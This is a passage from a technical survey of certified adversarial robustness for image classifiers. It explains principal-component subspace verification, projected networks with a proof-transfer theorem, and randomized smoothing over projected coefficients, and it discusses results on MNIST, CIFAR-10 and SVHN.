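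With an ε roughly four times as large, the restricted attack succeeded about as often as the ordinary one. It succeeded much more often than random changes of the same size. At ε = 32/255, people could still easily recognise the altered images, and the restricted changes were less noticeable than those made by ordinary attacks with the same ε.

Pfrommer and colleagues conclude that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable along directions that contribute almost nothing to the variance of the data. A proof restricted to the leading components would miss all of these attacks. But the fourfold difference shows that, for a given ε, attacks confined to the discarded directions are less dangerous than attacks in the whole space. On CIFAR-10, the discarded directions make up 2,452 of the 3,072 dimensions. For a random subspace of that size, the formula of Fawzi and colleagues would predict a factor of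 only 1.12. The comparison is rough because their formula measures the length of the change instead of the largest change to a pixel, but 4 is much larger than 1.12. The classifier seems much more sensitive to the leading components than to an equal number of random directions.

The factor might be smaller for other networks. Pfrommer and colleagues trained their classifier on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.15, about six times the typical residual per coordinate on CIFAR-10. Most of this noise lies in the discarded directions, so training on it probably made the classifier insensitive to small changes there. A better attack might also succeed with a smaller ε, because signed steps in the coefficients don't make the most efficient use of a per-pixel limit.

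In another experiment, they attacked a smoothed classifier, which averages its predictions over noisy copies of the image. This attack could also use the leading components, but only up to a total length R. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack:

| ε | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 76% | 65% | 54% |
| 16/255 | 71% | 60% | 50% |
| 32/255 | 59% | 50% | 39% |

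With no change along the leading components, raising ε from 8/255 to 32/255 lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Keeping ε at 8/255 but allowing a change of length 0.5 along the leading components lowered it by 22 points, even though 0.5 is much shorter than 1.74, the longest change that this ε allows. With R = 1, accuracy fell to 34%. Smoothed classifiers are difficult to attack well, so the true accuracies may be lower, but the pattern again suggests that short changes along the leading components reduce accuracy the most.

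### Where adversarial examples lie

Researchers have long disagreed about whether adversarial examples work by changing inputs along directions in which real data hardly vary. If they did, we could detect them by their unusually large coefficients along the last principal components, as Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. A proof restricted to the subspace would then also miss most adversarial examples.

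Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the measurement on MNIST and also found that adversarial examples had normal coefficients along the first components and much larger ones along the last. The black border of MNIST images caused this difference. The last 74 components account for less than 10^−30 of the variance and consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are nearly always zero in real images and slightly positive in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner could not detect any difference.

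They also generated adversarial examples that changed only the first components, and the detector failed to detect them. They then trained fully connected networks on the first K coefficients of MNIST images, for 26 values of K. The most robust network used 25 components, and fooling it required changes nearly three times as large as for the network that used all 784. However, a convolutional network that received images projected onto the leading components was no more robust than an ordinary one.

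The theory of Melamed and colleagues may explain this difference. A pixel that is black in every training image has no variance, so its weights in a fully connected first layer keep their random initial values unless regularisation shrinks them. An attacker can use these weights, but not after the last components are removed. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so the first-layer weights it uses at the border have been trained on the digits. If this explanation is right, a restricted proof on MNIST leaves out more when the network is fully connected, as verified networks often are.

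In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that networks place their decision boundaries along the directions that help distinguish the classes. They trained a network on artificial data with 100 coordinates, in which one direction separated two classes and the other 99 contained only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 when they searched the other 99 together.

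For real images, they used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond roughly to the leading principal components, since both represent broad, smooth patterns. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. When they swapped high and low frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the distances largely swapped too, so the pattern comes from the data and not just from the architecture. On CIFAR-10, the distances varied much less across frequencies, which suggests that networks use fine detail to classify these images.

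A proof restricted to a low-dimensional subspace therefore probably misses less on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, at least for convolutional networks like those Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested. They also found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, increased the distance to the decision boundary most at high frequencies, so restricted proofs may be less misleading for networks trained this way.

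One experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues seems to contradict Melamed and colleagues. They removed three quarters of the frequencies from every CIFAR-10 training image, so that the data lay exactly in a linear subspace of 768 dimensions. The theory predicts a steep slope in the missing directions, but a network trained on these images hardly responded to high frequencies at all. The most likely reason is that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used weight decay, a form of L2 regularisation, which shrinks untrained weights. Their network was also deep and convolutional, which the theorems do not cover.

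Real images also differ in their fine detail, so changes along the discarded directions do not necessarily make an image unrealistic. Even on MNIST, the high frequencies contain enough information to identify the digits. A network that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained on MNIST images without their lowest frequencies reached 98.7% accuracy on test images filtered in the same way. Ordinary networks seem to ignore this information because the low frequencies are sufficient. A network with a different architecture or training run could use it more, and a proof on the leading components would not reveal the difference.

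### Inputs from a different distribution

The network may later receive images that come from a different camera, have more noise or are in a different style, and these may vary along directions that the components miss. Suppose a new camera adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 to each coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image. With 620 components, about 80% of the squared length of this noise lies in the discarded directions. The noise raises the mean squared length of the residual from about 1.9 to 8, so its typical length doubles from 1.4 to 2.8.

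Other shifts stay close to the subspace but leave the range we verified. Brightening a photograph mostly changes its first coefficient. But adding 0.1 to every pixel is about three times the limit of ε = 8/255, so neither a proof on the subspace nor a proof on the full ε-box covers it.

We can verify a new image x′ on its own subspace U(x′), and the proof is as sound as for the original data. However, the old components may no longer include the most common changes among the new images. Computing new components would fix this, but we would have to repeat the earlier proofs, because a proof on one subspace does not apply to another. We also cannot infer the rate of successful proofs on the new images from a high rate on the old test images, though this is equally true of ordinary robustness verification.

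For M, the filtered images of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point to a more basic problem. They tested networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images on test images without the highest frequencies:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy without high frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.4% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 47.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.0% | 27.5% |

Removing fine detail made the DenseNet misclassify most of the images. Decoding an image from its leading principal components also removes fine detail, although these components are not exactly the same as low frequencies. If the DenseNet responds similarly to decoded images, a proof that its predicted class stays constant over a range of them may only prove that it gives the same wrong answer for all of them. This loss of accuracy can be avoided by training on filtered images. A DenseNet that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues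 trained on them from the start correctly classified 88.5% of filtered test images and 89.7% of ordinary ones.

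## Building the projection into the network

If a classifier ignores the discarded directions, a proof in k dimensions can cover all n input dimensions. We can make any classifier ignore them by encoding and decoding each input before classifying it. Given a network f, the projected network is

g(x) = f(μ + PₖPₖᵀ(x − μ)).

The projected network g is verified on the full ε-box, whereas subspace restriction verifies the original network on a smaller set of inputs. Two inputs with the same k coefficients have the same reconstruction, so g gives them identical scores. An attacker therefore cannot change g's scores by adding a multiple of a discarded direction to an image.

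The projected network g is still a ReLU network. We can write it as the encoder followed by h(z) = f(μ + Pₖz), a network that takes only k coefficients as input. Nolte and colleagues propose verifying h and transferring the result to g.

### The transfer theorem

Suppose we want to prove that g is ε-robust at an input x.

1. Take any y in the ε-box around x and write d = y − x, so that |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.
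2. The mean cancels when we subtract the coefficients of x from those of y, so the jth coefficient changes by pⱼᵀd.
3. In absolute value, this change is at most ε‖pⱼ‖₁, the bound that gave us the outer box for restricted queries.
4. Let δ = ε·max‖pⱼ‖₁, with the maximum over the first k components. Every coefficient of y then lies within δ of the corresponding coefficient of x. If h predicts a single class on this whole box of coefficients, g predicts that class at y.

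Since y could be any point in the ε-box, g is ε-robust at x in all n dimensions. The bound in step 3 is tight for any single coefficient, because the change d = ε·sgn(pⱼ), which moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its entry in pⱼ, reaches it exactly.

The L1 norm of a unit vector is between 1 and √n, so a proof for h with radius δ gives a radius between δ/√n and δ for g. Using a separate half-width ε‖pⱼ‖₁ for each coefficient makes the box smaller and the proof easier.

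(In the theorem as Nolte and colleagues print it, δ is max‖pⱼ‖₁, without the factor ε. Read literally, this would require a proof on the same enormous box for every ε. Their lemma and their numerical example both include the factor, so this is a misprint.)

In the earlier example with three inputs, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 10·max(0, x₃) and the only component is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The L1 norm of this component and the coefficient of x = (1, 1, 0) are both √2, so for ε = 0.3 we have to verify h on coefficients within 0.3√2 of √2. The decoder always sets the third input to zero, so h(z) = √2·z, and its minimum on this interval is √2·(√2 − 0.3√2) = 1.4.

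The projected network g computes x₁ + x₂, and its score is at least 1.4 on the full ε-box. At (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), g scores 1.4, while the original network f scores −1.6. The result proved on the line therefore holds for g throughout the three-dimensional box, but not for f.

### The constants for MNIST

The largest L1 norm among the first six components of MNIST is about 20, so a proof on a coefficient box of radius δ = 0.3 gives ε = 0.3/20 = 0.015, or about four of the 255 steps between black and white. The general bound of √n = 28 would give an ε of about 0.011.

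Verification quickly becomes difficult as ε grows. For ε = 0.1, the box has radius 2. The first six components hold at most 47% of a total variance of at most 75, and the sixth varies least, so its coefficient has a standard deviation of at most about 2.4. A box that extends 2 in either direction can cover much of that coefficient's normal range, and the network would have to predict the same class throughout the box.

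Random changes to the pixels move the coefficients much less than an attacker can. If each pixel changes by +ε or −ε at random, the change in any one coefficient has standard deviation ε, because the component has length 1. An attacker who gives each pixel's change the same sign as the component's entry for that pixel can move the coefficient by up to 20ε.

### Intersection and projection

For restricted queries, we intersected the ε-box with the subspace U(x), which left the coefficient changes w whose decoded change Pₖw stays within ε at every pixel. For the projected network we need a different set, the coefficient changes that some pixel change in the ε-box can produce:

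{Pₖᵀd : |dᵢ| ≤ ε for i = 1, …, n}.

This is the projection of the ε-box onto the subspace. It is a zonotope because it is the linear image of a cube. It contains the intersection, since encoding the change Pₖw gives back w. The coefficient box contains the projection.

The projected network is ε-robust at x exactly when h predicts one class on the projection, shifted to the coefficients of x. A proof on the intersection is not enough, because an attacker can also use pixel changes that leave the subspace. Although g ignores the component of such a change along the discarded directions, that component can reduce the largest pixel change, so the full change can stay within ε even when its component in the subspace would exceed ε on its own.

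For example, suppose that all images have three pixels and the same total brightness. The components could then be p₁ = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and p₂ = (1, 1, −2)/√6. The intersection and the projection are regular hexagons of different sizes.

| Set of coefficient changes | Area | What a proof on it establishes for g |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 5.2ε² | Robustness to changes within the subspace |
| Projection | 6.9ε² | ε-robustness |
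| Coefficient box | 9.2ε² | ε-robustness, but the proof may fail unnecessarily |

The projection has 4/3 of the area of the intersection, and the box has 4/3 of the area of the projection. With more components, the box can be much too large, because hardly any pixel change can push many coefficients to their limits at once.

Describing the projection by inequalities is only practical for very small k. With n pixels, the projection can have up to 2·C(n, k − 1) faces, which is 1,568 for k = 2 on MNIST but about 4.9 trillion for k = 6. A verifier can avoid these inequalities by analyzing g itself, with the encoder as the first layer and the ordinary ε-box as the input set.

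This works well with linear bounds such as those in CROWN. Suppose the verifier bounds the score from below by cᵀw plus a constant. On the coefficient box, the smallest value of cᵀw is −ε(|c₁|·‖p₁‖₁ + … + |cₖ|·‖pₖ‖₁). On the projection, it is −ε‖Pₖc‖₁, which is never lower and takes little extra work to compute. The verifier can still split on the k coefficients, since they are outputs of the first layer.

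Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, enclose the projection in a ball instead of a box. Its radius is ε times the largest L1 norm of any unit vector in the subspace, not just the k components. This largest norm lies between √k and √n. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so they compute an upper bound. In the three-pixel example, the norm is about 1.63 and the disc, with area 8.4ε², is tighter than the box.

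The constant is smaller when all the unit vectors in the subspace are concentrated on few coordinates. Awasthi and colleagues looked for such a subspace on CIFAR-10 with sparse principal component analysis, which favours directions with many zero entries. They kept 200 dimensions per colour channel, or 600 in total, and obtained a constant of at most 30.2. The possible range for 600 dimensions is 24.5 to 55.4. Their coordinates were discrete cosine transform frequencies instead of pixels, so this figure does not apply to the usual ε-box. The result suggests that choosing a subspace whose unit vectors have small L1 norms can reduce the loss in the transfer, although such a subspace would keep slightly less variance than ordinary principal components.

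### When the box contains a counterexample

Nolte and colleagues found misclassified points within δ = 0.3 of the coefficients of their image of a 9, yet they write that this implies the full network is robust at ε = 0.015.

The theorem does not support this. It turns a proof on the coefficient box into a proof on the ε-box, and here there was no proof because the coefficient box contained misclassified points. Those points do not show that the full network fails at ε = 0.015 either, since reaching them may require larger pixel changes. In the three-pixel example, no input in the ε-box reaches the corner of the coefficient box where both coefficients are largest.

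To find out whether a counterexample matters, we can compute the smallest pixel change that produces it. If it differs from the coefficients of x by w, we solve the linear program

minimise t
subject to pⱼᵀd = wⱼ for j = 1, …, k
and −t ≤ dᵢ ≤ t for i = 1, …, n.

The solution d is the pixel change and t is its largest entry. For MNIST, the program has 785 variables, which any modern solver can handle easily. We can add the constraints 0 ≤ xᵢ + dᵢ ≤ 1 to allow only valid images. If t is at most 0.015, then x + d is an adversarial example and the network is not 0.015-robust. If t is larger, this counterexample doesn't disprove robustness at ε = 0.015, although another one might.

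At the corner of the box in the three-pixel example, decoding the coefficients gives the change (5/3, −1/3, −4/3)·ε, whose largest entry is about 1.67ε. Subtracting ε/6 from every pixel leaves the coefficients the same and gives the linear program's solution, (3/2, −1/2, −3/2)·ε. Reaching the corner therefore requires changing some pixel by at least 1.5ε, so a counterexample there would not refute ε-robustness.

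With a TADS, we can decide the question completely by solving one such program for each path to a wrong class. Instead of fixing w, we require the coefficient change Pₖᵀd to satisfy the inequalities along the path. Because the box of radius 0.3 contains every point that a pixel change of 0.015 can reach, the network is 0.015-robust if and only if the smallest t over all the paths is above 0.015 (apart from ties between classes at exactly 0.015). For a graph of 51 nodes, this would take very little time.

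A failed proof can also give a positive result more quickly, though a weaker one. If the nearest misclassified point differs from x by δ′ in its most changed coefficient, then h is robust at every radius below δ′, and by the theorem g is robust for every ε below δ′/20. For example, if δ′ = 0.1, g is robust for every ε below 0.005.

### Fixed and retrained classifiers

The simplest way to build a projected network is to put the encoder and decoder in front of an existing classifier. However, the classifier learned from full images and may do badly on decoded ones, as the DenseNet did on images without high frequencies.

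Nolte and colleagues therefore also train networks directly on the coefficients. They replace the decoder and the first affine layer with a new layer that has k inputs, and train this smaller network from scratch. For small k, it was much more accurate than a fixed classifier with a projection in front, but still much less accurate than a network trained on all the pixels. The transfer theorem applies unchanged because its proof doesn't use the decoder.

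Both designs are older than the verification method. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) describes one version that passes the k coefficients to the classifier and another that decodes them first. For a linear support vector machine (a classifier with an affine score), training on either gives the same classifier. Training on coefficients takes less computation, but decoded images are easier to compare with the originals and have the layout that convolutional networks need.

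Bhagoji and colleagues argue that an ordinary network does not learn a suitable projection by itself in practice, even if its first layer has only k neurons and no ReLU, because standard training does not optimise for robustness. Fixing the projection in advance rules out every first-layer weight vector with a component along the discarded directions, however much it would help to fit the training data.

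A learned layer would still make verification k-dimensional, though, because the network would depend on the input only through k weighted sums. If aⱼ is the weight vector of the jth sum, changing each pixel by at most ε changes that sum by at most ε‖aⱼ‖₁. Steps 1 to 4 then work as before, except that ‖aⱼ‖₁ may exceed √n because aⱼ need not have length 1.

*Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise between a fixed and a learned layer, using the principal components as the initial weights of the first layer. This layer stays fixed for 30 epochs while the others train, and then all the layers train together for another 170. At the end of the first phase, the network is equivalent to one trained on the coefficients. In the second phase, the weights move away from the components, so the final network ignores a different set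 of directions. We can still transfer a proof, but we have to compute the L1 norms from the final weights, and the explained variance ratio no longer measures how much of the data the network uses.

In return, the network may be more accurate. Phan and colleagues added strong noise to MNIST images and kept enough components for 95% of the variance. A network trained on fixed coefficients did much worse than an ordinary network, but networks that could adjust their first layer eventually matched the ordinary one. On five smaller datasets, the adjustable networks mostly did better than both the fixed and ordinary ones. None of these experiments tested adversarial changes, so we do not know whether the second phase brings back the sensitivity that the projection removed.

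(They also state that encoding preserves the length of a noise vector. This is only true if the noise lies in the subspace. If the noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, encoding keeps a share of only k/n of its mean squared length.)

### Projection as an empirical defence

Bhagoji and colleagues proposed the projection as a defence against adversarial examples, not as an aid to verification, and tested it by attacking the resulting classifiers. Their explanation starts with linear classifiers. If one principal component coefficient has a standard deviation of 10 and another has 0.1, the classifier needs a weight 100 times as large on the second to give it the same influence. Large weights help an attacker because they let a small change to the input have a large effect on the score. Dropping the low-variance components removes many of the largest weights but little information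 about the class.

In tests by Bhagoji and colleagues, attackers who knew about the projection needed larger changes than before, and accuracy usually fell only slightly. The researchers acknowledge that this does not solve the problem, since many attacks still succeeded. Carlini and Wagner tested this defence by attacking networks trained on the first K coefficients, and concluded that it is not secure against someone who knows how it works. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) repeats this conclusion and argues that greatly reducing the dimension is unsuitable for image classification, because classifiers need detailed information about the image.

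Al-Najjar and Megyeri (2022) are more positive in *PCA improves the adversarial robustness of neural networks*. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST and on a similar dataset of clothing images, and let the attacker compute gradients through the projection. Networks with a principal component projection resisted attacks better than networks with a learned or a random linear layer of the same size. Robustness usually peaked at an intermediate number of components, and even the best networks remained vulnerable.

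I think these results are compatible. The projection seems to increase the size of the changes an attacker needs, at least for fully connected networks, but not by enough to make the classifier secure.

The transfer theorem holds even when adversarial attacks succeed, but successful attacks limit how often we can use it. If an attack finds an adversarial example within the ε-box, the example's coefficients lie in the box of radius δ, so h has a counterexample there and no sound verifier can complete the proof. If attacks often fool a network at a given ε, most attempts to verify it will fail too. It would make sense to combine the projection with adversarial training, which Al-Najjar and Megyeri also tried with some success.

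Bhagoji and colleagues also tested a transformation that shrinks the low-variance coefficients instead of removing them. It may be a reasonable defence, but it does not reduce the computation needed for verification, because the network still depends on all n dimensions.

### Objections to the projected network

The most obvious objection is that the proof is about g, which is a different network from f. Nolte and colleagues reply that a neural network is the result of heuristic training and has no value beyond its accuracy, so we may replace it with any network that is about as accurate and easier to verify. This is a good answer for a developer who has not yet released a classifier, but it does not help an auditor who has to assess a network already in use, because the proof for g does not apply to f.

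Similar test accuracy is also weak evidence that two networks are interchangeable, because one can still do worse on rare classes or on images from a new camera. A developer who deploys g should compare it with f separately on such inputs.

The guarantee also requires the deployed system to run the encoder after the last point at which an attacker can alter the input. If an attacker can change the coefficients or the decoded image, the theorem no longer applies. Rounding is a smaller concern, but in floating-point arithmetic, changes along the discarded directions can slightly alter the computed coefficients, so the proof should leave some margin.

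The projection can also make a classifier less robust. Suppose the inputs have ten pixels, the dataset has mean zero, and the projection keeps only the component p₁ = (3, 1, …, 1)/√18. Let the original network's score be f(x) = x₁. The input (0.6, 0.2, …, 0.2) is a multiple of p₁, so it has no residual, and the networks with and without the projection both give it a score of 0.6.

To bring the original score to zero, an attacker has to lower the first pixel by 0.6. The projected network computes

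g(x) = x₁/2 + (x₂ + … + x₁₀)/6,

and lowering every pixel by 0.3 reduces this by 0.15 + 0.45 = 0.6. The projection has halved the robust radius. The original network looked at one pixel, whereas the projected network estimates that pixel partly from the other nine, so an attacker can use all ten. This cannot happen to an affine score on an input without a residual if we measure changes by their Euclidean length, but it can happen with a limit on each pixel. We should therefore verify g and not assume that it is at least as robust as f.

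The projection also maps some inputs that should have different classes to the same point. In the first worked example, the data points (5, 8) and (7, 6) had the same coefficient. If they belonged to different classes, the projected network would misclassify at least one of them however well we trained it. It could still be provably robust at both, because robustness only requires the prediction to stay constant.

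This is a problem even for inputs with different coefficients. Suppose g assigns two images different classes, and we use the coefficient box to prove that g is ε-robust at both. Their boxes cannot overlap, so at least one coefficient must differ by more than 2δ, which is about 4 for ε = 0.1 on MNIST. The ε-boxes around the original images are disjoint if a single pixel differs by more than 0.2, which is true of almost any two digits. With k = 2, where the coefficients of 4s, 7s and 9s already overlap heavily, we cannot expect to classify many of these images correctly and also prove robustness at this ε.

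## Randomized smoothing in the projected space

A projected network for colour photographs may need hundreds of components, far too many for a verifier to list the network's linear regions. Randomized smoothing uses random samples, rather than an analysis of the network, to estimate how far an input can move before the prediction changes. Pfrommer and colleagues apply it to principal component coefficients instead of pixels.

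### From noisy copies to a radius

To classify an input x, we make many copies of it, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate, run an ordinary classifier on each copy and return the most frequent class. The ideal smoothed classifier returns the class that is most probable under the noise. Suppose this class has probability p > 1/2 at x. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the smoothed classifier also returns it at every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

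R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with p. If we move x in some direction, the probability of the class falls fastest when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to that direction. This boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x, and once x crosses it, more than half of the noisy copies land on the wrong side. With any other classifier consistent with p, the class keeps its majority for at least that distance. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for a network of any size.

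We cannot compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the most probable class, then typically another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. This bound replaces p in the formula. If it is 1/2 or less, the procedure abstains. With their usual settings, the chance of returning too large a radius is at most 0.1%. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the guessed class, the bound stays slightly below 1, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

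The network also has to recognise noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that the share of images with a correct, certified prediction drops sharply if the network was trained only on clean ones.

### Smoothing the coefficients

The projected version has four steps:

1. Encode x as k principal component coefficients.
2. Make many copies of the coefficients and add Gaussian noise to each.
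3. Decode every copy into an image.
4. Classify the decoded images and return the most frequent class.

Steps 2 to 4 are ordinary smoothing of a classifier with k inputs, so the formula above gives a radius R in the space of coefficients. If someone changes x by d, the coefficients change by Pₖᵀd. The prediction therefore stays the same for every d with

‖Pₖᵀd‖ ≤ R.

This condition limits only the part of d that lies in the subspace, so the certified region is a k-dimensional ball of radius R extended without limit along the n − k discarded directions. With three pixels and k = 2, it is an infinitely long cylinder.

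The region contains the n-dimensional ball of radius R around x, because encoding never makes a perturbation larger. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, had already smoothed in a lower-dimensional space to save computation, and they used this property to show that the radius also holds in the input space. Pfrommer and colleagues also certify the part of the region outside the ball.

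That part comes from the projection, not the noise, so deterministic proofs for a projected network extend along the discarded directions in the same way.

### The volume of the region

The region has infinite volume, so Pfrommer and colleagues measure only the part inside the cube of valid images. They shift pixel values to run from −1/2 to 1/2, with mid-grey at zero. The cube then has volume 1, and the volume of the region is the share of all possible inputs it covers. Computing this share exactly is difficult, but they prove that it is at least

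π^(k/2)/Γ(k/2 + 1) · rᵏ · (1 − 2r − 2t)^(n−k)

for any r that is at most R and less than 1/2 − t.

The product of the first two factors is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius r. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial, with Γ(j + 1) = j! for whole numbers j.

The last factor measures the room inside the cube along the discarded directions. It relies on a theorem by Vaaler: any flat slice through the centre of a unit cube has volume at least 1, measured in the slice's own dimension. For a cube of side s, a slice of dimension n − k therefore has volume at least s^(n−k). Two deductions reduce the side from 1:

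- 2r leaves a margin at the faces of the cube, so that adding any point of the ball cannot push a pixel out of range.
- 2t allows for a slice that misses the centre. Among all inputs with the same k coefficients as x, take the one closest to uniform grey. Its largest deviation from mid-grey is t.

Finding t requires solving a linear program, which took about 16 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and did not fit in memory for ImageNet. We need t only to compute the volume. To check whether a particular change lies in the certified region, we encode it and measure its length.

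A larger r makes the ball bigger but leaves less room along the discarded directions. The bound is greatest at r = k(1 − 2t)/(2n), or at r = R if R is smaller.

For example, if an image has two mid-grey pixels and we keep only the component (1, 1)/√2, then t = 0 and the best r is 1/4, so the bound is 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. The actual region is a diagonal strip across the square. It covers 58% of the square if R = 0.25 and 91% if R = 0.5, but the bound is 25% in both cases.

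### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Pfrommer and colleagues tested 500 images from each dataset, with a million noisy copies per image and a 0.1% chance of error. Their networks used 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and the base-10 logarithm of the median volume among correctly classified images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
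|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | −3175 | 91.4% | −1578 |
| Ordinary smoothing | 87.8% | −4377 | 92.6% | −4280 |
| ANCER | 87.4% | −3881 | 91.2% | −4031 |

For a small loss of accuracy, projection increased the median volume by 1,202 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and 2,702 on SVHN.

Eiras and others' method, ANCER, chooses the shape of the noise separately for each image to certify a large ellipsoid. This can invalidate the guarantee, because the radius formula applies only when both inputs receive the same noise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves that noise may vary between inputs as long as it is constant within each certified region. Pfrommer and colleagues left out the ANCER component that keeps certificates consistent, because it makes predictions depend on the order in which images arrive. The volumes for ANCER are therefore overstated, and projected smoothing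 still exceeded them.

They also tried a random subspace on CIFAR-10. Random directions reconstruct images poorly, so they kept 1,500 of them. The certified regions were generally worse than with 450 principal components.

### Whether volume is the right measure

Volume differences of a thousand orders of magnitude are easy to misread in 3,072 dimensions. On CIFAR-10, a cube with the median volume for ordinary smoothing would have sides of 0.038, while a cube with the median volume for projected smoothing would have sides of 0.093, about 2.5 times as long.

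A more serious problem is that the volume bound hardly depends on how robust the classifier is. For k = 450 and n = 3,072, the best r is 0.073(1 − 2t). Pfrommer and colleagues give 0.4 as a typical value of t for natural images, so the best r is about 0.015. The median volume for ordinary smoothing corresponds to a radius of about 0.5, and they found the radii in coefficient space were very similar. The bound therefore uses only a small fraction of the typical certified radius, and a much less robust classifier, with R = 0.02, would get the same bound on such an image.

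Putting t = 0.4 and r = 0.015 into the formula gives a volume of about 10^−3160, close to the reported median of 10^−3175. So the reported volumes depend mostly on the number of components and how far the images are from grey. The true volume increases with R, as in the two-pixel example, but the bound stops increasing once R passes the best r.

Volume is also a poor measure of the smallest change an attacker needs. The nearest point outside the region is still at distance R, in any of the kept directions. The result is much the same when the change to each pixel is limited to ε. Brightening all n pixels by ε is a change of length ε√n, nearly all of which is captured by the leading components of photographs. With R = 0.5, the region therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ε of about 0.009, or 2.3/255, which is practically the same as for ordinary smoothing with the same radius.

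In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) face the same gap between the certified region and the certified radius. They add more noise to some pixels than to others, so the certified region is an ellipsoid. The radius of the largest ball that fits inside it depends on the smallest noise level, however long the other axes are.

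A bad classifier can do well on any single score. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough samples. Its true certified region would also be the whole cube. Reporting accuracy alongside volume, as Pfrommer and colleagues do, exposes this extreme case, but still leaves an incentive to discard more directions as long as accuracy on ordinary images doesn't fall.

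Some of the extra volume may even be undesirable, because it can include valid images that have the same coefficients as x but should have a different class.

The main argument for volume is that a radius does not reflect a real benefit of the projection. When Pfrommer and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers along the discarded directions of CIFAR-10, a larger ε lowered the accuracy of ordinary smoothing, but projected smoothing stayed at 79%. When the attacker could also make a change of length 1 along the kept directions, projected smoothing fell to 35%, barely better than ordinary smoothing at ε = 8/255. The benefit is therefore greatest against attacks that mostly use the discarded directions. Reporting R and k separately would be clearer, because together with the components they describe the region completely.

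### Comparison with a deterministic proof

If we knew the class probabilities exactly, smoothing would give a guarantee as certain as a verifier's. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as converting class separation under noise into a deterministic guarantee over a ball. The uncertainty comes from estimating the probabilities by sampling. An error rate of 0.1% per image allows an average of up to ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000. More samples tighten the estimate of p but don't change the permitted error rate. We can choose a stricter rate, but that reduces the certified radius.

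Predictions also depend on random samples. The guarantee covers the ideal smoothed classifier, but the deployed system can only estimate the most probable class from noisy copies of the input, and it abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' system abstained on 12% of images with 100 noisy copies and on 1% with 10,000. They note that an attacker could make it abstain often with a change just inside the certified radius, where the probabilities may be almost tied. A deterministic proof for a projected network applies to the deployed network itself, apart from rounding errors, and each prediction takes a single pass.

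Smoothing has the advantage when k is large because the number of noisy copies does not depend on k, whereas the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with it. Smoothing over 450 components is therefore no harder than over six. However, reducing 3,072 dimensions to 450 saves little computation, since every decoded copy still has to pass through the whole network. *RRISE* (2026) puts the computation needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images by ordinary smoothing at over 1,500 GPU-hours, and proposes training a second network to predict the class probabilities instead.

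### Related work since 2023

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) confirms that a fixed projection after the noise preserves the ordinary guarantee, because it transforms the noisy copies of any two inputs in the same way. If an encoder comes before the noise, we also need a proven limit on how far it can move the centre of the noise when the input changes. Principal components have such a limit because the coefficients never move further than the input. A learned nonlinear encoder would need a separate proof.

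They mainly study a different operation, discarding some of the noisy copies. Suppose a system rejects nine copies in ten, and the network assigns 90% of the rest to one class. Only 9% of all copies are then both accepted and assigned to that class, so using 0.9 as p in the radius formula can give a false guarantee. They tested a published filter that keeps a copy only if the network is more than 90% confident, and confirmed that the predicted class changed within the claimed radius for 12 of 128 selected images.

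One could similarly reject noisy images that lie too far from the principal component subspace. Khilji and colleagues prove that the formula remains valid if the accepted inputs form a fixed convex set. The inputs whose residual is below a given length form such a set, so the formula still holds.

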